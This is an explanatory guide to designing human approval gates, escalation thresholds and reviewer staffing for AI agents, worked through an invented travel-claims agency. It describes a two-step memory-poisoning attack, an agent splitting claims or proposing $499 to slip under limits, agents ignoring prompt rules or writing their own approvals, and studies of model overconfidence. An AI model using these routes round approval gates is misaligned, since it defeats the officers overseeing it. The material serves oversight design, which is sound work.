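Dayos, an automation company whose own account appears in IMDA's framework, narrowed the classes by scoring each type of IT support ticket on how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30 per cent, and never touches the riskiest 10 per cent. But Dayos puts access requests in the lowest-risk tier and permission changes in the highest, and giving somebody access often means changing a permission. A rule should therefore name the action in the software, such as writing to the table of permissions, rather than the kind of request that led to it.

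### High-stakes actions

The invented agency could hold every payment above $500 for approval, including the $4,800 claim. But a traveller, or an agent instructed to pay claims quickly, might get round this rule by splitting a $1,200 journey into three claims of $400. The limit should therefore apply to the total the agency pays to the same traveller, or into the same bank account, over 30 days.

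That version also goes wrong. A dialysis patient who claims $45 three times a week would pass $500 in about four weeks, and the system would hold her payments every month. A reviewer should be able to approve the whole series once, with a total and an end date.

An amount also measures only what the agency might lose, not the harm a refusal could do, so a second rule could hold every refusal of medical travel for approval. That rule would miss a refusal if the agent had recorded the journey as "other", so it should use the journey type the traveller entered on the form.

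### Irreversible actions

The agency could require approval before it pays a bank account for the first time. If an established claimant receives too much, staff can usually contact her and arrange repayment, but a stranger with a new account may disappear. The agency could also require approval for permanent deletions and for letters that contain free text.

This rule can miss actions that look reversible but have permanent effects. Suppose the agent closes a claim as a duplicate. An officer can reopen it with one click, but closing it also starts a timer that deletes the receipts after 30 days. If the traveller complains after that, nobody can check the claim. The designer should check what each action sets off, and either hold the action for approval or remove any effect that can't be undone. Here, it would be easier to turn off the timer for claims that the agent closes.

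### Atypical behaviour

IMDA's two examples of atypical behaviour are an agent that enters a system outside the scope of its work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Similarly, the invented agency could hold a claim if the agent opens another traveller's file or if the fare is more than twice the median for the same route.

The fare rule would repeatedly hold the claims of a wheelchair user who needs an accessible taxi. Her fares are unusual for the route but normal for her, so the rule should also compare them with claims that officers have already approved for her. Common errors are a worse problem because they look typical. If the agent misread every receipt from one bus company, the wrong fares would gradually become the median. The agency should therefore calculate the median from claims that officers decided.

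Some harmful sequences of actions consist entirely of typical steps. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), on the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes an attacker who plants two instructions in an agent's long-term memory at different times. One is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the other is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each instruction seems reasonable, but an agent that follows both sends the data out of the organisation.

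In the invented agency, the agent might update a traveller's email address and, a week later, email her a copy of her claims. If an impostor made both requests, he would receive a list of her hospital visits. A rule based only on the current action would allow both steps. A better rule would require approval for any disclosure within 14 days of a change in contact details. The designer can write such rules only for sequences she has thought of, which is another reason to remove powers that the agent rarely needs.

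### Limits set by users

People may want stricter limits than the organisation requires, and IMDA suggests letting them choose their own, such as having to approve purchases above a certain amount. In the invented agency, a traveller whose carer files her claims might ask to confirm any claim above $100 before the agent pays it.

A user may also choose a limit that is too loose. A manager tired of interruptions could raise the $500 limit to $5,000, so the system should let users tighten the agency's limits but not relax them. It should also tell the traveller when a payment is waiting for her approval, because she may have forgotten the limit she set.

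### Decisions that the law reserves to a person

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which helps Australian agencies prepare legislation, distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgement. Its examples of judgement include deciding whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. An agency that wants to automate such a decision should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Any system that itself makes decisions under legislation, even simple ones, needs express legislative authority.

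A designer can start by searching a scheme's rules for words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "satisfied". Suppose an agency pays for a taxi only if the traveller made reasonable efforts to use public transport. The agent could collect the timetable and the traveller's explanation, but an officer would decide whether those efforts were reasonable.

This trigger fails if somebody has already turned the judgement into a fixed test. If the agent's rules define reasonable efforts as two searches for a bus, the word "reasonable" no longer appears and no claim waits for approval. A traveller who knew that no bus served her village would lose her fare because she hadn't searched. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel notes that Senate committees look for systems that inflexibly apply set criteria to decisions that depend on the merits of each case.

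The legislation must also name someone, usually a minister or senior official, as ultimately responsible for automated decisions, but this doesn't mean that anyone has read the claim.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that the agency running the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) will be able to use computer systems for administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least 7 days before they start. Parliament has since passed the bill, as the department announced in *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*.

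The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), told the Senate inquiry that the original bill would allow many types of administrative decision to be automated. An article from UTS (2026) cites evidence to Parliament about a tool that assesses older people for aged-care funding. Officials could not change its results, which reportedly made the tool's failures worse. An approval step would have the same weakness if reviewers could only confirm a result, even when they could see it was wrong.

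Australia has no general statute on automated government decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading work on a framework. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill from 7 September, proposes a mandatory one. Until one of these becomes law, an agency has to rely mainly on the legislation for its own scheme to work out its list of reserved decisions.

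### Where to put the check

Writing "Ask an officer before you pay more than $500" in the agent's instructions does not guarantee that it will ask. The language model processes that sentence along with the claim, the receipts and everything else in its context. It might follow the instruction many times and then pay $4,800 without asking, perhaps because a claimant's document contained a contrary instruction. IMDA warns that such prompts may be bypassed or "forgotten", and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* also recommends permission gates and approval workflows, not just prompts.

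An approval gate belongs in the software that carries out the action. When the agent requests a payment of $4,800, the payment system compares the amount with the limit and checks for an officer's approval. If there is none, it holds the payment and creates a request for approval. The agent has no other way to send the money, so the model's reasoning doesn't affect whether the payment is held.

Criterion AGT.3.6 of the DTA's addendum supports this design. Its notes call for safeguards in the "decision logic so agents cannot bypass approvals upon task completion". A prompt does not meet that standard, even if an agency counts it as part of the decision logic, because it cannot guarantee that the agent will wait for approval. AGT.3.6 is only a "should", as is AGT.3.5, which covers approvals for high-impact tools. AGT.3.3 is a "must", and its notes include limiting each agent to the tools it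 needs and preventing it from giving itself access. An agency can therefore get much of the same protection under AGT.3.3 by giving the agent permission to pay no more than $500.

Three mistakes can defeat a gate in the right place:

- *The agent can write the approval.* If it can fill in the "approved by" field, it can approve its own payment. Only the officer's login should be able to create that record.
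- *The approval is too loose.* If an officer approves $480 and the agent then changes the amount or the bank account, the approval should lapse.
- *There is another route.* If the agent can also upload a file of bulk payments, the limit has to apply there too.

A gate can test only the data it receives. It can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't detect that a receipt for a "medical" journey came from a beach resort. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards may work better for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules. The agency could use another model to flag such receipts, as long as the gate still enforced the hold.

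### What the reviewer sees and can do

IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk and leave out long logs and raw data. For the $4,800 claim, the invented agency's screen might show:

- the exact action: "Pay $4,800 to the account ending 302"
- the rule that held it: "More than $500 in 30 days"
- the receipts, and the traveller's own explanation
- anything that does not match, such as a hotel bill dated after the return journey
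- the deadline, and what will happen if nobody answers

Reviewers need the receipts because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. IMDA also suggests including a confidence score, but the agency should first check the score against real outcomes. A reviewer who sees a wrong claim marked "97 per cent confident" could be misled into skipping the receipts. The DTA's addendum adds that escalations should be accessible, so an officer who uses a screen reader must be able to review a claim as easily as her colleagues.

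Approve and reject buttons are enough for a simple request, such as access to a database. An expense claim usually needs an edit option as well, so that the officer reviewing it can, for example, exclude an extra hotel night and pay the remaining $3,950. The log should keep both the amount claimed and the amount paid. "Reject" is ambiguous for a claim, since the officer may want to refuse it, request another receipt or only stop this payment. Each of these choices needs its own button.

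The designer must also decide what the agent does after a rejection. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user answers "No" and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working. This is useful when a programmer wants a different solution. In a claims service where payments of $500 or more need approval, however, the agent might respond to a rejection by proposing $499. A rejection should therefore lock the claim until an officer releases it.

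For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects. Reviewers may just type "OK" in an empty box, but a specific question, such as "What shows that the traveller made this journey?", is harder to answer without looking at the case. The answer would also help a second officer if the traveller appealed. The agency should reserve such questions for a few cases, because too many requests encourage people to approve without reading.

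Sometimes it is better to approve a whole plan than each step separately. Suppose a faulty update has wrongly refused 300 claims, and the agent proposes to reopen them, recalculate the fares, pay the travellers and send apologies. Approving each step would take at least 1,200 decisions, and the officer would not see the whole operation in any single request. If she reviewed the full plan, she could notice that the apologies were due to go out before the payments.

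But an agent can drift from its plan, so the approval needs limits that software enforces. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes this arrangement for its payroll agent in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense caps and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The invented agency's officer could similarly approve the 300 listed claims, up to $200 each and $40,000 in total. Any step beyond those limits would need her approval again.

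### When nobody answers

Reviewers are sometimes away or miss messages, so every rule needs a default for when nobody responds. IMDA's default of denying the action works well when the agent tries to open another traveller's file. It works less well when the held action is a refusal, because blocking the refusal still leaves the traveller without money.

The invented agency might use these defaults, counted in working hours:

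| Held action | Goes to a second reviewer after | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening another traveller's file | No second reviewer | Deny after 10 minutes |
| First payment to a new bank account | 1 day | Keep holding; ask the traveller to confirm the account |
| Payment of $4,800 | 1 day | Keep holding; open a formal review after 10 days |
| Refusal of a $40 fare for a hospital trip tomorrow | 2 hours | Pay before the office closes; check later |

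Somebody could abuse the last default after learning that small claims late in the day go through unchecked. The agency could allow one such payment per traveller each month and send any others to a manager on call.

Holding a claim indefinitely may be worse for the traveller than refusing it, because she has no decision to challenge. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), if officials do not decide a request for an unscheduled reassessment of a person's plan within 90 days, the law treats it as refused. The person then has a right to review and doesn't have to keep applying. But 90 days is far too long to wait for a train fare, and the invented agency should open the review itself, because a traveller who is ill or confused may never ask for one.

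If a claimant also doesn't reply when an officer asks for a missing receipt, the agent should not close the claim after one unanswered email. The NDIS must try to reach someone at least five times, through her preferred means of contact and over three to four months, before it can suspend her plan. Attempts made while she is in hospital or homeless do not count, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. A travel claim probably doesn't justify five attempts, but the exception for hospital patients suits a scheme that pays for hospital journeys.

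### Tencent's CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy is a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose engineers use it to plan, write, test and deploy software. IMDA's framework includes a case study of its permissions. This is the company's own account, and it has no figures for how often users reject a request or how many mistakes they catch. The default rules are:

| Action | Approval | How long the approval lasts |
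|---|---|---|
| Read files | Not required | |
| Edit files | Required | One session |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) | Required | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch a web page | Required | Not specified |
| Use an external tool | Depends on "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, with a trust check for each new server | Depends on the rule |

Users and organisations can adjust these settings for each project. Tencent suggests looser rules for a prototype and stricter ones for a project with access to secrets or live systems.

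Surprisingly, approval for file edits expires with the session, although programmers can often undo them, while approval for a shell command that could delete a database may be permanent. The permanent approval is narrower, but the designer of a claims service should not copy it for payments, because she learns little about the next payment from approving one. Anthropic documents the same two durations for Claude Code, so they are not unique to Tencent.

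CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes to back up a database and assures the user that this is a "read-only operation". That is true of the original database, but the command also creates a second copy of all its data. The explanation mentions the copy but doesn't warn that it could be the greater risk if the database contained medical records.

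Tencent claims in a case study that a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has already approved that kind of command. Its example is an approved web request with a second command attached that writes an unexpected file. *Permission Rules*, in CodeBuddy's documentation, explains how this could work. The software splits a compound command and allows it only if every part matches an "allow" rule. But the documentation also states that "allow" rules from trusted sources can bypass the command safety check. The protection therefore seems narrower than the case study suggests, unless the two texts describe different versions of the product.

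The documentation shows two further gaps. A rule that forbids CodeBuddy from editing a protected folder does not stop it from running a short program that changes the folder, so the user also needs a sandbox, which restricts what any program can reach. CodeBuddy also has a bypass mode that skips most approvals, although "deny" and "ask" rules still apply and an organisation can disable the mode.

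The order of the checks is worth copying. The software checks "deny" rules first, and a "deny" rule in any layer of settings overrides every "allow" rule. If an action needs approval but the software cannot show the request to anyone, it denies the action. In the invented agency, a "deny" rule could cover changing bank details, an "ask" rule could cover paying more than $500, and an "allow" rule could cover reading the claimant's own file. No officer should have a bypass mode, or a button that tells the agent not to ask again about payments.

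## Setting the escalation threshold and the staff to meet it

A rule that holds every payment above $500 will not catch a $60 claim that the agent has misread. For doubtful cases like this, the designer needs an escalation threshold, which is the estimated probability of error above which a case goes to a reviewer. The right threshold depends on what an error costs, what a review costs and how many errors reviewers catch. The threshold largely determines how many reviewers the agency needs.

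### Deriving the threshold

The calculation uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that the agent's decision on a claim is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong decision takes effect
- d, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches and corrects
- c, the cost of one review

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer checks the claim, the agency pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, from the errors she misses. A review is therefore worthwhile when

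p × L > c + p × (1 − d) × L

which simplifies to p × d × L > c. The threshold is c / (d × L).

Suppose that in the invented agency c is $12, L is $400 and d is 0.6. The threshold is 12 / (0.6 × 400), or 5 per cent. A claim with a 10 per cent chance of error has an expected loss of $40 without a review. A review lowers the total to $28, with $12 for the review and $16 for errors the officer misses. For a claim with a 2 per cent chance of error, a review would raise the total from $8 to about $15.

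L should include the traveller's loss, such as a missed hospital appointment, as well as the agency's, so it varies widely between decisions. One threshold for all of them would be too strict for some and too lax for others:

| Loss from an error | Threshold if reviewers catch 60% of errors | Threshold if they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% | Never worth a review |
| $400 | 5% | 15% |
| $4,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

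Reviewers also change some correct decisions. If they change a share f of them, and each wrong override also costs L, the threshold becomes (c + f × L) / ((d + f) × L). With f at 1 per cent and d at 0.6, the threshold rises from 5 to about 6.6 per cent. Such a small f matters because about 95 of every 100 decisions on claims near the threshold are correct, so reviewers see far more correct decisions than wrong ones.

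### Why a weak reviewer is a warning

If d fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold would triple to 15 per cent, and claims with a 5 to 15 per cent chance of error would no longer go to an officer, though they would be no safer than before. For a claim with a 10 per cent chance of error, a $12 review would prevent only $8 of expected loss, so the agency would skip the review and accept the full expected loss of $40. The queue would get shorter, and a manager who looked only at its length might mistake this for an improvement.

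The formula compares letting the agent act with sending the case to this particular reviewer, and both options may be unacceptable. Suppose a wrong refusal would do $5,000 of harm, its probability is 2 per cent and d is 0.2. The expected loss is $100. A review costs $12 and prevents $20 of that loss, so the claim qualifies for escalation, but an expected loss of $80 remains after the review.

The agency should therefore also set a limit on the expected loss that remains after review. If it cannot meet that limit, it could give reviewers better evidence, or take away the agent's power to refuse such claims and have officers decide them from the start. If neither is possible, it should not use the agent for these decisions. The agency also has to measure d, for example with seeded errors, because assuming a value of 0.6 could hide this problem.

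### The reject option and learning to defer

The idea behind the formula goes back at least to Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify something, and how its error rate depends on how often it declines. Declining to classify became known as the reject option.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the simple version of the rule, in which declining to answer always has the same cost c, measured as a share of the cost of an error. The system should answer only if it is at least 1 − c confident. In the invented agency, a review costs 3 per cent as much as an error, so the agent would need to be at least 97 per cent confident. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for language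 models. The rule matches the formula above when d is 1, meaning the reviewer catches every error.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a system is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse, so the system should make the prediction itself. They called their method "learning to defer", because the system learns when to hand over a case by taking into account the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. They also proved that the method reduces to the reject option if the decision-maker's expected loss is the same for every case.

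Mozannar and Sontag showed that, if asking the expert costs nothing, a system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allowed for a cost each time the system asks, and the formula with wrong overrides is a version of that rule. It sends a claim to a reviewer if she would reduce the probability of a wrong outcome by more than c / L.

A designer can apply this by estimating d separately for each kind of error, without training a new model. If the invented agency's officers catch 80 per cent of misread fares but only 20 per cent of forged receipts, the thresholds are 3.75 per cent for misread fares and 15 per cent for forged receipts. The high threshold for forgeries is a reason to buy better forgery checks.

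Some experimental evidence supports dividing the work by confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested different arrangements in an online fact-checking task. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. But showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work this way.

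### Whether the agent knows when it is wrong

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of p. An estimate is calibrated if it matches the system's actual error rate, so that about 5 in every 100 claims given a 5 per cent chance of error are wrong. The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the model how confident it is, but in recent tests its stated confidence was often far too high.

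Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then had agents built on the same models review the finished work. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers predicted success 73 per cent of the time on average, but the true rate was 35 per cent. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence but did not remove it.

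A newer model was no better at predicting its own success on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it could probably solve. For the 87 valid problems, its average estimated chance of success was 62 per cent, but it solved 10 per cent of them.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models from six companies on finding facts in a folder of financial documents, which is closer to claims work than unsolved mathematics is. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, the models answered between 68 and 81 per cent of the questions correctly, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The audit has a single author, who works for a company, and some of its findings depend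 on how the automatic grader scored the answers.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had more encouraging results. Fifteen models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, and the two best were about as well calibrated as a human volunteer. But five did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence. Newer models were not always better, so an agency should repeat its checks after every update.

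Even a relatively well-calibrated model may have too large an average error for this purpose. The three best-calibrated models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had average calibration errors of 12 or 13 percentage points, more than twice the invented agency's threshold. But one of them, GPT-5.2, was off by less than 1 point at its highest confidence level. Most routine claims would be at that level, so the agency needs to test calibration at the confidence levels it will use.

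An agent also needs a score for the whole claim, because small risks at each step add up. If the agent takes six steps and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of spoiling the result, the chance of a wrong decision is 5.9 per cent. That is high enough to escalate the claim, even though every step looks safe. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) give such compounding errors as one reason why methods built for single answers do not suit agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed.

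### A calibrated score can still be useless

A useful score has to separate wrong decisions from correct ones as well as be calibrated. Suppose 30 of the invented agency's 2,000 daily decisions are wrong, counting small errors as well as the 10 serious ones in the earlier example. If the agent gave every claim a 1.5 per cent chance of error, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but no claim would reach the 5 per cent threshold and officers would see none of the 30 wrong decisions.

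Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found almost exactly this problem in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, when they asked a small language model to score its own answers to reading questions. The scores had an average calibration error of only 7 percentage points, but they clustered so tightly that no threshold could select a group of answers that was even 90 per cent correct.

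They then trained a simple predictor on the model's internal state. When the threshold was set so that 95 per cent of accepted answers were correct, the predictor could accept 62 per cent of all answers without review. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, this fell to 21 per cent, even with a new threshold. The study used one small model, and both authors work for a company, but the fall is a good reason for the agency to train and test a predictor on its own claims.

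An agency that rents a model usually can't read the model's internal state. It can instead train a predictor on the text of the claim and the decision, although this worked much less well at the 95 per cent target. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate predictor of this general kind that rated some answers less than 1 per cent likely to be correct when the model's stated confidence was 100 per cent, and all of those answers were wrong.

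Scores that are consistently too high or too low are easier to correct. A standard method called Platt scaling fits a curve that converts the scores into more accurate probabilities. It removed nearly all the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex in the programming tests. However, it doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help if wrong decisions score about as high as correct ones. GPT-5.2-Codex had this problem too, because when Kaddour and colleagues compared a successful task with a failed one, the successful one had the higher score only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

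Even with a good score, the model should not decide whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, then let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at about 53 per cent accuracy, but the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point only at 91 per cent. Stating the relative costs in the prompt barely helped one model unless it also reasoned at length first. After fine-tuning, the choices were nearly perfect, but only about 84 per cent were correct when the researchers no longer supplied the accuracy figure. The invented agency should have its payment software compare the score with the threshold, as it compares an amount with a limit.

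### How to check calibration

1. **Draw a random sample of decisions.** It must include claims that the agent settled without review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes the gap that otherwise arises in fraud detection, where nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was really fraudulent. In the invented agency, a refused traveller may simply give up, and her claim would never appear among the known errors.

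2. **Have officers decide the claims again.** They should not see the agent's decision or its score, and a second officer should settle the difficult ones.

3. **Compare scores with results.** Staff group the claims by score, such as 0 to 2 per cent, 2 to 5 per cent and 5 to 10 per cent, and compare the average score in each group with the share that was wrong. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each group. The Brier score avoids grouping, since it is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one.

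4. **Count the errors on each side of the threshold.** If 12 of 30 errors have scores below 5 per cent, reviewers will never see those 12, however careful they are.

5. **Rescale the scores and test them on new claims.** A curve will look better than it is on the claims that staff used to fit it.

The sample needs to include many claims with scores near the threshold. If 10 of 200 claims with scores around 5 per cent are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 per cent. With 2,000 such claims and the same proportion wrong, the range narrows to between 4 and 6 per cent, but checking them would take one officer more than 33 working days. The invented agency could start with 200 and add more each week.

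The agency can also check the scores quickly without grouping the claims. The scores for a day's claims should add up to roughly the number of errors among them. If 300 claims have scores above 5 per cent, at least 15 of them should be wrong. If careful reviews found only 5, the agency should correct the scores before hiring anyone to deal with the queue.

### Matching the threshold to the staff

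Suppose the scores are sound and 300 claims a day exceed the threshold. The invented agency's four officers can review 240, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 1,200 claims, and a newly escalated claim waits five days.

| Officers | Reviews they can do in a day | Share of capacity used | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 125% | Grows by 60 a day |
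| 5 | 300 | 100% | Grows by 60 each time an officer is away for a day |
| 6 | 360 | 83% | Shrinks by up to 60 a day after a busy period |

Five officers are enough only if none of them is ever away. If each took 20 days' leave a year, the agency would fall 6,000 reviews behind, with no spare time to catch up. A sixth officer lowers utilisation, the share of capacity in use, to 83 per cent, so one officer can be away without the queue growing. If somebody also has to watch the monitoring screen all day, the agency needs a seventh. Claims held by fixed rules, such as the $500 limit, also count towards the 300.

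Slack also makes each review more expensive. An officer costs $720 a day, or $12 a review when reviewing 60 claims. Six officers cost $4,320, or $14.40 for each of the 300 reviews, which raises the threshold from 5 to 6 per cent. The designer should therefore calculate the threshold and the staffing together, and repeat until neither changes much.

**Raising the threshold** is the cheapest response to a small shortfall. If the invented agency stopped reviewing the 60 least risky claims each day, which have an average 5.5 per cent chance of error, it would miss about 2 errors that officers would have caught. Those errors would cost about $790 and the agency would save $720 on reviews, a net loss of about $70 a day.

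The loss grows quickly as the agency cuts more reviews. If only one officer were available and the agency dropped 240 reviews with an average 7 per cent chance of error, it would save $2,880 but lose about $4,030. About 10 more avoidable errors a day would reach travellers. A named official should approve any increase in the threshold that the agency makes because it lacks staff, and the oversight register should record the extra errors the official has accepted.

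When capacity is fixed, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates were far too high, for example, but about 71 per cent of the time a problem it solved had a higher score than one it failed to solve. The invented agency could rank claims by p × d × L each morning and review the top 240. It would also need a maximum wait, or a claim just above the threshold could stay at the bottom of the queue indefinitely.

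*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that assigns each case to a particular person and treats each analyst's capacity as a hard limit, which can change from day to day. The best analyst therefore gets only the cases where she makes the most difference. In fraud tests with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent, but real analysts may be less predictable.

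Adding staff makes more sense when the shortfall is large or lasting, or when the dropped claims could do serious harm. Recruiting and training officers takes months, so the agency also needs a temporary measure.

Slowing the system is a poor permanent solution. If 15 per cent of claims need review, 240 reviews a day are enough for 1,600 claims. The agency would leave the other 400 undecided each day, although 340 of them need no review, so its queue would grow by 400 a day instead of 60. Slowing it for a few hours is useful when escalations suddenly jump, because the cause may be a fault that affects every claim. If the agency can identify the affected type of claim, it should slow only that type.

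### Who has to wait

A single threshold applied to every claim can still delay some people far more than others. Suppose 200 of the invented agency's daily claims come from rural travellers, whose bus drivers write receipts by hand. These are hard for the agent to read, so it escalates 84 of the 200 claims, or 42 per cent. It escalates 216 of the other 1,800, or 12 per cent. With a five-day queue, review delays rural claims by an average of 2.1 days and the others by an average of 0.6 days.

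Models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so withholding predictions in uncertain cases can widen existing disparities, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Average accuracy can hide this problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model skip uncertain cases generally improves its overall accuracy but can widen the gap between groups.

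The designer should first check calibration for each group. If claims with handwritten receipts have an average score of 10 per cent but only 3 per cent are wrong, most of the reviews are unnecessary. Staff should then rescale those claims' scores, which corrects the cause without a separate rule for rural people.

If the scores are right, rural claims are riskier, and raising their threshold would replace delays with errors. That might help travellers when the error is a small overpayment, but would hurt them when it is a wrongful refusal. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes how to adjust an existing system to meet set limits on both unfairness and the number of cases it leaves undecided. This method can't determine which limits are fair, or whether the law allows different thresholds for different groups.

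The cost of a review should also include the harm from waiting. If a delay costs a traveller $10, c rises from $12 to $22 and the threshold for holding her payment rises to about 9 per cent. The agency could also review claims in order of when people need the money, so that a rural traveller with an appointment on Thursday does not wait behind someone travelling next month.

Reviewers can add to the unfairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if a reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased model should send her fewer of that group's cases. A public agency should also correct or replace her, since travellers who appeal may meet her again.

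Every month, the invented agency should compare groups of travellers by the share of their claims escalated, their typical wait and the share of escalated decisions that officers changed. If officers change 10 per cent of escalated decisions for most travellers but only 2 per cent for rural ones, rural travellers may be waiting for reviews that rarely help them. Before the agency reduces those reviews, a second officer should recheck a sample, because the first officers may be missing errors.

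## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

The escalation threshold depends on how many wrong decisions reviewers catch, and that number can fall almost to zero while every case still gets approved. Reviewers fail differently from operators, whose attention declines as they watch a stream in which little happens (the vigilance decrement). A reviewer receives one case at a time with a proposed answer and has to click something, so she can look busy all day after she has stopped judging the cases.

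### Why reviewers stop judging

The best-known cause of automatic approval is automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake it leads to. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an officer in the invented agency overlooks a forged receipt because the agent listed no concerns. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the officer refuses a valid claim that the agent has wrongly marked as a duplicate.

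Approval fatigue comes from repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who click through many approvals stop paying close attention to what they approve. A more reliable agent probably makes this worse, as more reliable automation does for operators. For this reason, IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing earlier studies, note that time pressure and complicated tasks may also increase over-reliance. An officer who has eight minutes for a claim with six receipts will be tempted to read the agent's summary instead of the receipts.

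Disagreeing can also be harder for her than agreeing. Suppose an approval at the invented agency takes 7 minutes but a rejection takes 25, because the officer has to write to the traveller and get a supervisor's signature. With a target of 60 claims in an eight-hour day, she has time for only three rejections. If four or five of the day's claims are wrong, she can't meet the target without approving some of them. Fear of blame may also push her to approve, since a wrong payment she approved looks like the agent's mistake, while a wrong rejection looks like hers.

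Some reviewers make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion: they ignore a system's advice after seeing it go wrong, even when the system is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle find the right answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion in tasks that involve predicting what people will do. Checking a receipt is closer to diagnosing a fault, so automation bias is probably the larger danger for a claims service. But an officer who has seen the agent misread three bus receipts in a week may start redoing every bus claim by hand.

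Criterion 8 of the Australian technical standard recommends, but does not require, that agencies mitigate over-reliance, under-reliance and aversion among their staff. An agency that simply pressed its officers to reject more claims would reduce over-reliance but worsen the other two problems.

### Officials who receive wrong advice

Some of the best evidence that officials can resist wrong advice comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

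The county later found that a technical fault had put wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated them and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. Workers investigated 66 per cent of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the corrected score would not have labelled mandatory. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose corrected score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

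The workers' suspicions seem to have been justified. After the investigations, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases in that range, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

However, the workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, and even the corrected score could be inaccurate for the child.

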